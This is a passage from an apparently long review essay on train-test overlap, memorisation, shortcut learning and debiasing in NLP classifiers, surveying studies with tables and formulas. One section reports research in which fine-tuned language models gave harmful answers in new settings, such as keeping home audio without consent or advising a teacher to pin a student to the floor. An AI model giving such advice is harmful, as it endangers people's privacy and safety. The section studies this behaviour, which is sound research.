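| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, learned similarity | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, word similarity | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The first three systems look up passages in Wikipedia before answering, while T5-11B and BART rely on what they learned in training. The last two programs only find the most similar training question and copy its answer. One of them slightly outscored BART overall and matched DPR on repeated questions. The subsets ranked in the same order for every system on the other two datasets.

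This is strong evidence that the systems' overall scores depended on repeated questions, but weaker evidence about how much overlap alone contributed, because the subsets also differ in other ways. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are less likely to appear in the subset with new answers, so its questions may be harder for any system. The copying programs also show that none of the advantage on repeated questions has to come from a shortcut, since they retrieve the stored answer to a particular question without learning any general cue.

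### Changing how repetitive the training data are

Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, tested the effect of changing the training data, which sorting test items can't show. Using four summarisation datasets, they built training sets by leaving out any example that would make a four-word sequence occur in the summaries more than a set number of times. In XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, a limit of two kept 44,000 of the 204,000 training examples.

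The team grouped the test articles by the share of four-word runs in their human-written summaries that also appeared in training summaries. They scored the models mainly with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word runs a generated summary shares with the human one. On the articles with the least overlap, models trained under the strictest limit scored up to 95 per cent as high as models trained on all the data. The extra, more repetitive examples mainly helped with articles whose summaries resembled the training summaries.

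A stricter limit also means less training data, so the team ran another comparison with training sets of equal size. On XSUM, models trained on highly repetitive summaries averaged 19.35, and those trained on varied ones averaged 18.33. On the most novel articles, however, the models trained on varied summaries did best in all four datasets. Even with equal amounts of training data, then, repetition in the training set raised the average score but made the models worse at unfamiliar material.

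Some of the models' errors looked like shortcut use. Given an article about the congressional investigation into the Capitol riot of January 2021, three models trained on XSUM all wrote about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, which the training summaries mention several times. To measure such errors, Choubey and colleagues changed or added facts in test articles and checked whether the summaries reflected the edits. For example, they changed the date of a painting from 1602 to 1802 and counted a summary as incorrect if it still called the painting a 17th-century work.

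Models trained on all the data gave an incorrect fact in 36.0 per cent of cases, compared with 24.0 per cent under the strictest limit on repetition. This test comes closer to measuring reliance than a score for each band does, because it shows whether changing the training data changes the output. The improvement came mostly from models leaving the fact out more often under the strictest limit (41.0 per cent against 29.7), since they got it right about equally often (35.0 against 34.3). A looser limit of 25 repetitions did better, with 45.0 per cent correct and 28.7 per cent incorrect. These models had different amounts of training data, so repetition may not be the only cause.

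The results do not carry over directly to classifiers, because the repeated wording was in the summaries that the model learns to produce, and a classifier outputs only a label.

### A correlation across artificial languages

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) reports a direct correlation between overlap and performance. Tarshish and colleagues examined a neural network that other researchers had prepared to learn languages from very few examples. They used 56 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For each language, they trained the network on 10 or 100 strings, for much longer than the original researchers had, and tested it on a million strings.

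Overlap here is the share of test strings that occur in the training set. Languages with more overlap had lower final test loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the strings. The correlation between overlap and loss was −0.75 with 10 training strings and −0.65 with 100. Well and colleagues conclude that the network performed well where it could memorise.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the networks memorised training strings, because the languages also differ in how predictable they are. In one of them, nearly 96 per cent of the test strings are "a" or "aa", so a network that had learned the rule perfectly would also have a low loss. The learning curves are better evidence. In languages with little overlap, test loss rose as training continued, while training loss kept falling. A language's predictability doesn't change during training, so this rise must come from the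 network fitting the training strings too closely. The experiments did not test for shortcuts.

### Word frequencies in pre-training data

Language models first train on a very large general collection of text, called a pre-training corpus. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, investigated whether a model does better on a benchmark when the words in its pre-training corpus have similar frequencies to those in the benchmark. They measured the match with cross-entropy:

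H = −Σ P_test(w) × log P_train(w)

The sum runs over all words w. P_test(w) is the word's share of the benchmark text and P_train(w) is its share of the pre-training corpus. A lower value means a closer match.

In one study, researchers trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters on different corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. In their main comparison, of three corpora on eight benchmarks, corpora with lower cross-entropy, which indicates greater overlap, always gave higher scores. The best corpus varied with the benchmark, so the pattern is not simply due to one corpus being better than the others. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, had a cross-entropy of 11.19 on the school science questions of ARC Easy, and a mid-sized model trained on it scored 65.9. The figures for C4, a general web corpus, were 11.65 and 54.6. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense,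 C4 had both the lower cross-entropy and the higher score. However, the eight benchmarks are not independent tests, because there were only three corpora and benchmarks on similar subjects tend to favour the same one.

A simple count of shared words would not have shown the pattern, because words found in each corpus made up about 99.9 per cent of the benchmark text. BLEU's single-word precision would have the same problem, since it mostly measures whether a word occurs at all. Cross-entropy did not reflect every gain in score either. When Chung and Kim enlarged the FineWeb-Edu sample from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens, cross-entropy stayed at 11.19, but a small model's score on ARC Easy rose from 57.0 to 62.4.

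The relationship did not hold on several other tests. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the closest-matching corpus gave a score of 61.0, while the other two gave 80.5 and 80.9. Cross-entropy also did not explain scores on mathematical word problems or across languages. Chung and Kim warn against using cross-entropy to compare the difficulty of different benchmarks.

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They compared two pre-training corpora with a range of benchmarks, using several similarity measures. Similarity correlated with performance on multilingual datasets, but on the other benchmarks the measures correlated neither with accuracy nor with each other. Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement, since Chung and Kim hold the benchmark fixed and change the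 corpus.

Even where scores rise with overlap, the cause may be useful learning. Educational web pages share many words with science questions because they teach science. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) searched a pre-training corpus for pairs of related phrases, one from a test question and one from its answer. In all but the smallest models, scores generally rose with the number of such pairs in the corpus. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have memorised more, or may have generalised better after seeing more relevant text.

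To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues tested whether the models' probabilities correlated with phrase frequencies in the corpus. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and not significant for translation. The groups of MMLU questions also clearly differed in difficulty. Small models scored below 10 per cent on one group, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and that group contained more mathematics and reasoning.

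### Memorisation, easier items and shortcuts

Memorisation means storing the label of a particular training example and reproducing it when the same text or a similar one appears. A shortcut is a general cue, so it also affects texts that resemble no training example. Memorising the label of one negative review does not help a classifier with an unrelated review, whereas a classifier that relies on the word "not" will apply that cue to every review that contains it. Removing duplicates should therefore eliminate much of the benefit of memorisation but leave the benefit of a shortcut intact.

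The fake-news audit *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* used a corpus in which 19.4 per cent of the test articles also occurred word for word in training. Removing the duplicates lowered a simple classifier's F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.987. The real articles all came from one news agency, and the classifier could recognise its house style. Removing the agency's name as well lowered F1 to 0.981, and deleting the thousand most influential words still left it at 0.926. On LIAR, an independent set of fact-checked political statements, this kind of classifier ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. Some of that failure may be due to LIAR's statements being much shorter than the articles. The audit still shows that a classifier can rely heavily on a shortcut after the copied articles are removed.

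Shortcut reliance can also change while overlap barely changes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes film-review classifiers trained on data in which certain actors' names were associated with one sentiment. When only 1 per cent of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier misclassified every test review in which the name conflicted with the sentiment. Names in so few reviews would have almost no effect on corpus BLEU.

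The effect of overlap can look much larger than it is when the test items that overlap with training are also easier than the rest. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, trained classifiers to assign product codes to short descriptions of purchases by US state governments. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so after a random split about 60 per cent of the test descriptions also occurred in training. On the Californian data, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 54.0 per cent on descriptions it had seen and 29.6 per cent on new ones, a gap of 24.4 points. Gupta then split the data again, keeping all copies of a description on the same side, so that every test description was new. Accuracy was 40.4 per cent, only 3.4 points below the overall figure for the random split.

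The discrepancy probably arises because a random split leaves mostly rare purchases among the new descriptions, and these are harder to classify. Gupta adds that the second split makes the training set more varied, which helps the model. The size of the drop also depends on the model. A program that copies the code of the most similar training description lost 8.6 points. On Amazon purchases by agencies in Washington State, this program scored 87.5 per cent after a random split, compared with 87.1 for DistilBERT. When no test description had occurred in training, it scored 79.5 and DistilBERT 83.0.

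In some datasets, repeated items hardly affect scores. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that 34.1 per cent of test items also appeared in the training data, but word-based classifiers scored only about one F1 point lower on the unseen items, and a classifier based on short runs of characters scored only 0.1 points lower. A program had generated the product names by combining a limited set of elements, so the unseen items were still very similar to the training items. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) notes that a search for shared five-word runs can also miss paraphrased copies in a test set.

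In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) mixed labelled examples, including a randomly chosen part of the test set, into BERT's pre-training text. They then fine-tuned the model and compared its accuracy on the test items it had seen with its accuracy on the rest. Because the choice was random, the two groups were equally difficult on average. When the examples appeared 200 times, accuracy on a five-way sentiment task was almost 40 points higher for the seen items.

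Memorisation didn't always raise the score. In one experiment with much more ordinary text in the training data, BERT was 15 points better at recalling the labels of seen items than at guessing the labels of unseen ones, but its accuracy on the task was less than one point higher for the seen items. Magar and Schwartz conclude that a model can memorise test data without exploiting them. Their design isolates the effect of having seen an item, but it doesn't test for shortcuts, because a shortcut would help equally with seen and unseen items.

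The experiments from 2020 to 2023 used models that are now several generations old, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. Later work confirms that training on test material can raise scores. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which inserted benchmark answers into a language model's pre-training data, found that the effect grew with repetition but could fade as training continued. Gupta also found that text classifiers score higher on repeated items, but that comparing seen with unseen items can exaggerate the benefit. None of this later work establishes that high overlap indicates shortcut reliance.

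### Why scores for individual items are more informative

Most of these studies measure overlap for each test item and compare accuracy between groups of items. This is much more informative than a single number for the whole dataset. Average nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.5 if half the test items are copies of training texts and the other half share no words with any training text, but it is also 0.5 if every item has a similarity of 0.5. A model that memorises would have a much greater advantage on the first test set.

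Separating test items into groups also lets researchers check for other explanations, such as the changing share of positives in BC3ACT or the rarer answers among Lewis and colleagues' new questions. Corpus BLEU pools the matches, so it doesn't show which items share wording with the training set or whether the classifier got those items right.

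## Debiased training data and debiased models

Claim B treats a fall in train-test overlap after debiasing as a sign that the classifier relies less on shortcuts. Most of the experiments below use statistics that, unlike BLEU, link words to labels and are therefore more likely to reflect shortcut reliance. If a classifier can stay biased after one of these statistics improves, a fall in BLEU is even weaker evidence that the classifier has become less biased.

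### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, chose two tasks in which no single word should predict the label: natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where a classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Real datasets are far from this ideal. In SNLI, a large inference dataset, "nobody" occurs in 2,381 training examples, and 2,368 of them are contradictions.

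The team left the texts alone and gave each example i a weight qᵢ, which sets how much it counts in training. They looked for weights that would make every label equally common among the examples containing any given word w:

(sum of qᵢ over examples with w and label y) / (sum of qᵢ over examples with w) = 1 / (number of labels)

For "nobody", the 13 exceptions would need two thirds of the word's total weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as a typical contradiction. Because thousands of words share the same examples, the team searched for the weights that minimised the total squared deviation from this target across all words that occurred at least 100 times.

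The table shows the average imbalance, which is the gap between a label's share of the examples containing a given word and its share of all examples. It also shows the imbalance for 200 randomly chosen two-word phrases in each dataset. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, and QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora.

| Dataset | Words reweighted | Word imbalance before | Word imbalance after | Phrase imbalance before | Phrase imbalance after |
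|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The method failed on a fourth dataset, MNLI, which covers several genres of writing. Its word imbalance started at only 0.022 and rose to 0.084, so the team left MNLI out of later experiments.

To test the classifiers, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, excluding stop words, and collected the test examples that contained any of them. They put an example in the "usual" group if its label was the one associated with the word it contained, and in the "unusual" group if it was not. An example with several of the words could be in both groups. A classifier that ignores these associations should be about equally accurate on the two groups.

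A *permutation test* checks whether a difference could be due to chance. It keeps the total number of correct answers fixed and considers every way of distributing them among the examples. The p-value is the share of these arrangements in which the usual group does at least as well as it actually did. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, three times on each version of the data.

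| Dataset | p-values, original weights | p-values, new weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| QQP | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Reweighting weakened the evidence of bias on every dataset, but the evidence remained overwhelming on SNLI and QQP. RoBERTa might have picked up the bias in pre-training, so the team also trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, from scratch, and all of them were biased. On QQP the p-value dropped from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶², although reweighting had removed more than two thirds of the word imbalance.

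These p-values show that a gap in accuracy survived, but they don't measure its size, because even a small gap can produce a tiny p-value with enough test examples. Some of the gap may also come from the examples. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal anyone's preferences, so hypotheses containing "favorite" are nearly always neutral, and the few exceptions may be poor examples that any classifier would find hard. Reweighting SNLI improved the balance of most of the words used in the test, but it reduced the average imbalance by only 30 per cent. The experiment is strong evidence that a better word-label statistic doesn't guarantee an unbiased classifier, but weaker evidence about how much reliance remained.

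More surprisingly, reweighting the data worsened bias on two-word phrases. The paper's abstract lists this among its findings about trained models, but Serrano and colleagues measured it in the reweighted data. They suggest that models may learn the phrases' associations and reproduce those of the single words along with them, but they did not test this explanation.

The enlarged set of film reviews in the worked example has the same weakness, since "not good" is always negative and "not bad" always positive. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) uses a similar toy dataset built from "not", "very", "good" and "bad". A model can fit it perfectly by learning what the phrases mean or by memorising which phrase goes with which label. Balancing the phrases as well would prevent memorisation from working, but it could also remove information the model needs for the task. A developer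 therefore can't simply keep balancing longer phrases until no shortcut is left.

### Generating and rewriting data

Reweighting only changes how much each existing example counts, and 13 sentences with "nobody" offer little variety at any weight. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) added new examples in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text generator, to write labelled pairs of sentences, and kept a pair only if a separate classifier gave its label a probability above 95 per cent. They then worked through the data in batches and rejected any example with a feature among the 20 most strongly associated with its label.

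They measured association with a *z-statistic*:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 for three labels. For "nobody" and contradiction, p̂ is 2,368/2,381 and z is 68.4.

In the original SNLI, the highest z-statistic for each label was between 422 and 436, compared with 15 to 18 in the debiased version. The figures above 400 all belong to one feature, the prediction of a model that reads only the hypothesis. Single words had much lower z-statistics in the original dataset, such as 102.2 for "outside" with entailment and 92.9 for "sleeping" with contradiction.

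A feature with a z of 17 can still predict the label perfectly, because z grows with the number of examples. If a feature occurs in 300,000 examples, a z of 17 means the label's share is within about 1.5 percentage points of a third. But a phrase that occurs 145 times, always with the same label, also has a z of 17.

Wu and colleagues then trained BERT on the new data. Its accuracy rose from 80.3 to 82.8 per cent on SNLI-hard, which contains only test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, but fell from 90.5 to 88.1 per cent on the ordinary SNLI test set. With a debiased version of MNLI, accuracy rose from 54.4 to 67.7 per cent on HANS, a test set in which words shared between premise and hypothesis are often misleading. This is the best support for changing the training data, because the team reduced specific associations, retrained the same kind of model, and found that it did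 better where the shortcuts fail.

Filtering alone achieved much less. When the team filtered the original SNLI without adding generated examples, accuracy on SNLI-hard was 80.5, almost unchanged. The gap between the ordinary and hard scores shrank from 10.1 points to 4.4, but only because the ordinary score fell to 84.9. Filtering also cut the training set from 549,000 examples to 127,000, so it is hard to separate any fall in reliance on shortcuts from the effect of less data.

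The team didn't compute train-test BLEU, but the direction in which it would change is predictable for some of their datasets. The filtered SNLI is a subset of the original, so its clipped precisions can't exceed the original's when all training texts are used as references. Another version kept all of SNLI and added 593,000 filtered examples, which can't lower the precisions. This version raised accuracy on SNLI-hard to 81.8, while adding the same number of generated examples without debiasing gave 80.9. Debiasing therefore appears to have worked in a case where BLEU would almost certainly have stayed level or risen.

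*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) rewrites training texts and reports corpus BLEU between the training and test sets. The method scores each text by how far its distinctive words and their positions differ from those in texts with other labels. GPT-3.5 rewrites the highest-scoring texts in several ways and checks that the label still fits. The rewrite with the lowest score replaces the original, and the process repeats. The test set is left unchanged.

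The table gives the results on FEVER and on FEVER-Adversarial, a test set that the team regards as free of shortcuts.

| Measure | FEVER, original | FEVER, rewritten | Adversarial, original | Adversarial, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-test corpus BLEU | 13.33 | 12.02 | 11.02 | 22.41 |
| BERT F1 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| RoBERTa F1 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 73.1 | 76.1 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the rise in overlap with FEVER-Adversarial as evidence of debiasing, because the rewritten training data look more like a test set without shortcuts. This is the reverse of claim B, under which the same rewriting would count as a slight success on one test set and a serious failure on the other, even though F1 rose on both.

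The rise in BLEU also makes the improvement in F1 harder to interpret. Models often score higher on text that resembles their training data, so the classifiers may have done better on the adversarial set partly because its wording was closer to that of the new training data. The team calculated repetition rates to rule out leaked test material, but similar phrasing can raise scores even if no test material was copied. The gain also depended on which model rewrote the data. When Llama 3.1 replaced GPT-3.5, BERT's F1 on the adversarial set was 69.6, no better than with the original data.

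The team's other data measure was a count of "no" and "not" in the claims. The abstract reports half as many bias-related terms, while the body of the paper gives reductions of 36.2 per cent and about 40 per cent. In natural language inference, the largest gain came from training BERT on SNLI and testing it on MNLI, where F1 rose from 62.8 to 67.9. The paper calls this an increase of 8.14 points, but it is an increase of 5.1 points, or a relative increase of 8.14 per cent.

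A good classifier needs "not" to tell "not bad" from "bad", so fewer negations are not an ideal target. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that balancing the data generally improves performance, even though a separate program can still detect the supposedly spurious feature in the model's internal representation. Its explanation is that some of these features help determine the label in combination with others. A debiased model can therefore still represent "not", as long as it doesn't base its prediction on that word alone.

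### Reliance on a different shortcut

The data statistics in these studies cover only the features that someone chose to count. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six datasets to see what happens to the features nobody counted. Three consist of number sequences and three of sentences, and each dataset contains two planted shortcuts. They debiased BERT against only the first shortcut, as a developer unaware of the second would.

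One task is to decide whether two sentences end in synonyms or antonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence ending in "illness" are a synonym pair. For the first shortcut, the team changed "hate" to "like" in some synonym pairs and to "love" in some antonym pairs. For the second, they added the opening "What we think" or "What we believe" to each sentence, using the same opening for both sentences in synonym pairs and different ones in antonym pairs. They measured reliance as the share of predictions that followed a shortcut. Because the shortcuts were independent of the right answers in the test, a model that ignored them would score about 0.5.

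Before debiasing, BERT scored 0.902 on the first shortcut, the words "like" and "love", and 0.750 on the second, the openings. After the team reweighted the training examples to counter the first shortcut, the scores were 0.486 and 0.999. BERT had stopped following "like" and "love" but now followed the openings almost every time. Its accuracy on sentences with neither shortcut barely changed, from 67.6 to 67.1 per cent.

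The team tested three debiasing methods on each dataset, and reliance on the second shortcut rose in 15 of the 18 combinations. All three exceptions used confidence regularisation, which trains a model to be less certain about examples that contain the known shortcut. Deleting examples can also increase reliance on the second shortcut. When the team added wrong labels to the synonym data and removed all the examples with the first shortcut, BERT relied on the second more than under any other method.

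The planted shortcuts were simple and strongly predictive, and an ordinary dataset may not offer such an easy replacement. The experiment still shows that a good score on a known shortcut can be misleading, since a developer who counted only "like" and "love" would have thought the debiasing had worked perfectly.

Removing every shortcut doesn't ensure that a model learns the task. In versions of the datasets with only one shortcut, debiasing brought BERT's reliance on it close to 0.5 in most cases. But on a task that required common sense to work out what a pronoun referred to, accuracy stayed between 50 and 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

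### Changing the training objective

Developers can also reduce shortcut reliance without changing any text. In *product of experts*, they first train a biased model on only the suspected shortcut, such as the wording of the hypothesis. While training the main model, they multiply its probability for each label by the biased model's, rescale the products to sum to 1, and calculate the loss from the result. At test time, they use only the main model.

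Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping" and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives each label a probability of one third, the product is also 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so training does little to teach the main model the cue. If the correct label is entailment, the loss is 3.0, and training corrects the main model strongly.

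Wu and colleagues also tried this method on the original SNLI. Accuracy on SNLI-hard was 82.9, practically the same as with their debiased dataset, and accuracy on the ordinary test set was 90.3, compared with 88.1 with the debiased dataset. They ran the method only once and tuned its settings for the evaluation set, so the comparison may slightly favor it. Combining it with the debiased data raised accuracy on SNLI-hard to 84.5.

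*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from April 2026, tests a simplified version on ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters. It doesn't multiply probabilities but weights each training example by

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label and ε is a small constant. Examples on which that model is confident therefore count for less. Unlike a true product of experts, this formula also lowers the weight of examples on which the biased model is confident and wrong, which are the most useful ones for unlearning a shortcut.

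After debiasing, the share of test examples on which the main model agreed with the biased, hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45.00 per cent, while accuracy went from 89.30 to 89.10 per cent. Agreement shouldn't drop to zero, because a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model on exactly the examples that model got right, which were 45.80 per cent of the total. Debiasing thus brought agreement close to the level expected of a very good classifier.

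Elsewhere the study reports hypothesis-only accuracy of 57.7 per cent, which is incompatible with the agreement figure of 45.00 per cent, because two models with accuracies of 89.10 and 57.7 per cent must both be right on at least 46.8 per cent of examples. The study also gives no spread across repeated runs, and its comparison of different exponents is a simulation. It reports higher accuracy on 150 test examples that combine negation with many shared words, at 82.7 per cent against 78.9, but that is a difference of only about six examples.

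Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) provide stronger evidence in *UNMASK*. They trained BERT on MNLI with three random seeds, using a version of product of experts that also reweights examples. Accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 64.99 per cent, while accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary training. RoBERTa, which already scored 74.48 per cent on HANS with ordinary training, gained 4.08 points.

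The same study shows that models trained on the same data can differ in which features they rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten surface features that predicted labels in MNLI, then edited them out of examples to see whether predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it raised the odds of the associated label about tenfold. *CoBA* (2025) uses a language model to break texts into simple statements and rebuild them with fewer biases. Its results suggest that data made to counter one model's biases may not work for another.

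### Whether a fall in overlap shows debiasing

Debiasing a classifier does not require reducing the overlap between training and test data. Product of experts does not alter the training or test texts, so BLEU between them stays the same, yet classifiers trained this way do better on examples where shortcuts fail. Adding filtered examples to SNLI also improved results on SNLI-hard, without removing any of the original wording.

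A fall in corpus BLEU also doesn't guarantee that a classifier relies less on a shortcut, although the evidence for this is less direct. None of these experiments showed corpus BLEU falling while a classifier's reliance on a particular shortcut stayed the same. The film-review example shows only that this can happen. Serrano and colleagues' classifiers stayed biased after an improvement in a statistic much more closely related to the shortcut than BLEU is. Even when a rewrite removes one cue, the classifier may switch to another, as BERT did in the synonym task.

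A change in BLEU can still show how much a rewrite altered the shared wording, if the settings and amount of text stay the same. It can also help interpret a classifier's new score. In RAZOR's case, BLEU on the adversarial set doubled, which is a reason to check whether the classifiers improved because they relied less on negation or because the test had become more familiar.

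## Experiments that reworded the test questions

Rewording only the test questions reduces their overlap with the training data without changing the model, so any consistent change in its answers must come from the new wording. Studies that vary the training data can't isolate the effect of wording, because they also change the model. If a model's behaviour depends on test questions sounding like its training data, that behaviour should weaken as the shared wording disappears.

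Experiments that reword the test questions are relevant to claim A, that high overlap indicates shortcut reliance. They can't support claim B, which is about changes in the model. Most of them use language models that write answers or choose between sentences, so the results only partly apply to classifiers.

### Good advice in the wrong setting

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting. They then asked the models similar-sounding questions in settings where the same kind of advice would be harmful. They used two Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in three domains.

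The training questions paired with the privacy test questions were about research data. One asks whether a wildlife survey should filter background signals out of its recordings or keep them, and the training answer is to keep the raw sound. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should get consent before it keeps background signals from people's homes. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B recommended getting consent. Afterward, it recommended keeping the raw recordings because the noise can reveal when people are at home.

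One training question on gender equality is about pairing animals for breeding, where sex is a legitimate criterion. The matching test question is about preventing discrimination in a mentorship programme. For physical safety, a training answer lists punches for a boxer to throw, and the test question is about how a teacher should respond to a fight between students. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B suggested using a wrist lock and pinning the attacker to the floor.

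Another language model scored each answer for misalignment, meaning how harmful or inappropriate it was in its setting. The team used a threshold of 70 to count an answer as misaligned. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Test questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
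| Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The team calls this effect *context confusion*. It occurred mostly when the test questions matched the training topic. Models trained on the privacy or physical-safety data, for example, gave misaligned answers to at most 5.3 per cent of the gender-equality questions. Something the matching questions share must therefore trigger the behaviour. Wording is the obvious candidate, because the team deliberately wrote test questions to resemble the training questions.

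### How much of the effect survived rewording

To test this, Bakman and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6-Luna paraphrase the test questions under three different instructions. Each instruction required the model to preserve the question's goal, intent and constraints.

- **Maximum difference:** make the wording as different from the original as possible.
- **Influential words removed:** avoid 20 words that strongly affected the fine-tuned model's answers.
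- **Influential words kept:** paraphrase the question but keep any of those 20 words that it contained.

The team calls the influential words *booster tokens*. To find them, it first listed words that were common in both the training answers and the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers. In the privacy example, "raw", "preserve" and "timestamps" occur in both. The team then masked each input word in turn and measured how much the probabilities of the listed answer words changed. For each model, the 20 input words with the largest effects, excluding function words such as "is" and "at", became the booster tokens.

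The team also measured how similar each test question was to its paired training question, using Jaccard similarity, BLEU-1 (which counts only single words) and BLEU-4 (the standard version). These measures can differ widely. For example, 11 of the 26 words in the smart-home question also occur in the wildlife question, so BLEU-1 is 42 on a 100-point scale and Jaccard similarity is 0.31. But the two questions share no run longer than three words ("for later analysis"), so BLEU-4 is 0 without smoothing. Many BLEU-4 scores across the whole dataset were also close to zero.

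On all three measures, every kind of paraphrase was substantially less similar to the paired training question than the original test question was. Similarity was generally somewhat higher with the booster tokens than without them.

The effect on the misalignment rate varied by domain. On privacy, maximum-difference paraphrases lowered the rate in all four models, and lowered it more in the Llama models. Removing the booster tokens lowered the rate by a similar amount or slightly more, but the rate remained substantially higher than before fine-tuning. On gender equality, paraphrasing lowered the rate substantially in the Qwen models, though the rate stayed well above its original level. The effect in the Llama models was smaller and less consistent. On physical safety, paraphrasing had little consistent effect in any model.

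Shared wording therefore explains part of context confusion on privacy and gender equality, but little of it on physical safety. The best evidence that particular words matter is that paraphrases that kept the booster tokens generally brought the privacy rate closer to its level on the original questions. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the paraphrases both with and without the booster tokens, so paraphrasing itself can't explain why the rate was lower without the tokens.

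The remaining effect may still depend partly on surface wording. The team compared each test question only with its paired training question, but a paraphrase worded less like that question can still share phrases with other training questions. The booster tokens also exclude function words, and a paraphrase is likely to keep many of them.

Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to similar internal representations, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads a question. Before fine-tuning, the models' representations of matching training and test questions were almost as similar as those of pairs of training questions. When the team made the representations of training and test questions less similar during fine-tuning, misalignment fell substantially in most settings, which suggests that the similarity helps cause the behaviour. However, representations can also reflect surface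 features such as the form of a question, so the result does not separate the effect of meaning from that of form.

In another experiment, the team raised overlap and reduced harm. They split the privacy test questions into two groups, added 50 questions from one group, with appropriate answers, to the 1,000 training examples, and tested the model on the other group. Misalignment fell to about its level before fine-tuning. As with the examples that Wu and colleagues added to SNLI, the larger training set could not have lowered BLEU's pooled precisions, yet the model improved because it learned from the new examples what to do in the new setting.

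### Rare synonyms and familiar phrases

Wording seems to have mattered more in a study of models that had not been fine-tuned. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, tested whether language models do better on phrases that are common in their pre-training data. They used OLMo 1B and 7B and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, whose developers have published the training text. These models, from 2023 and 2024, are far weaker than current ones.

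The team's *Instance Popularity Score*, or IPS, measures how common a test item's phrases are. It counts how often each run of seven tokens in the item occurs in the pre-training corpus. It then ranks these counts against those of the whole test set and gives each run a score from 1, for the least common tenth, to 10, for the most common. The IPS is the average:

IPS(x) = (1 / |G|) × Σ popularity(g)

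Here G is the set of seven-token runs in item x, and the sum covers every run g in that set. An item whose runs score 10, 8, 4 and 2 has an IPS of 6. For tasks with two options, the team subtracted the wrong option's IPS from the correct option's and divided the difference by the correct option's IPS. If the correct option scores 6 and the wrong option scores 4, the result is 0.33.

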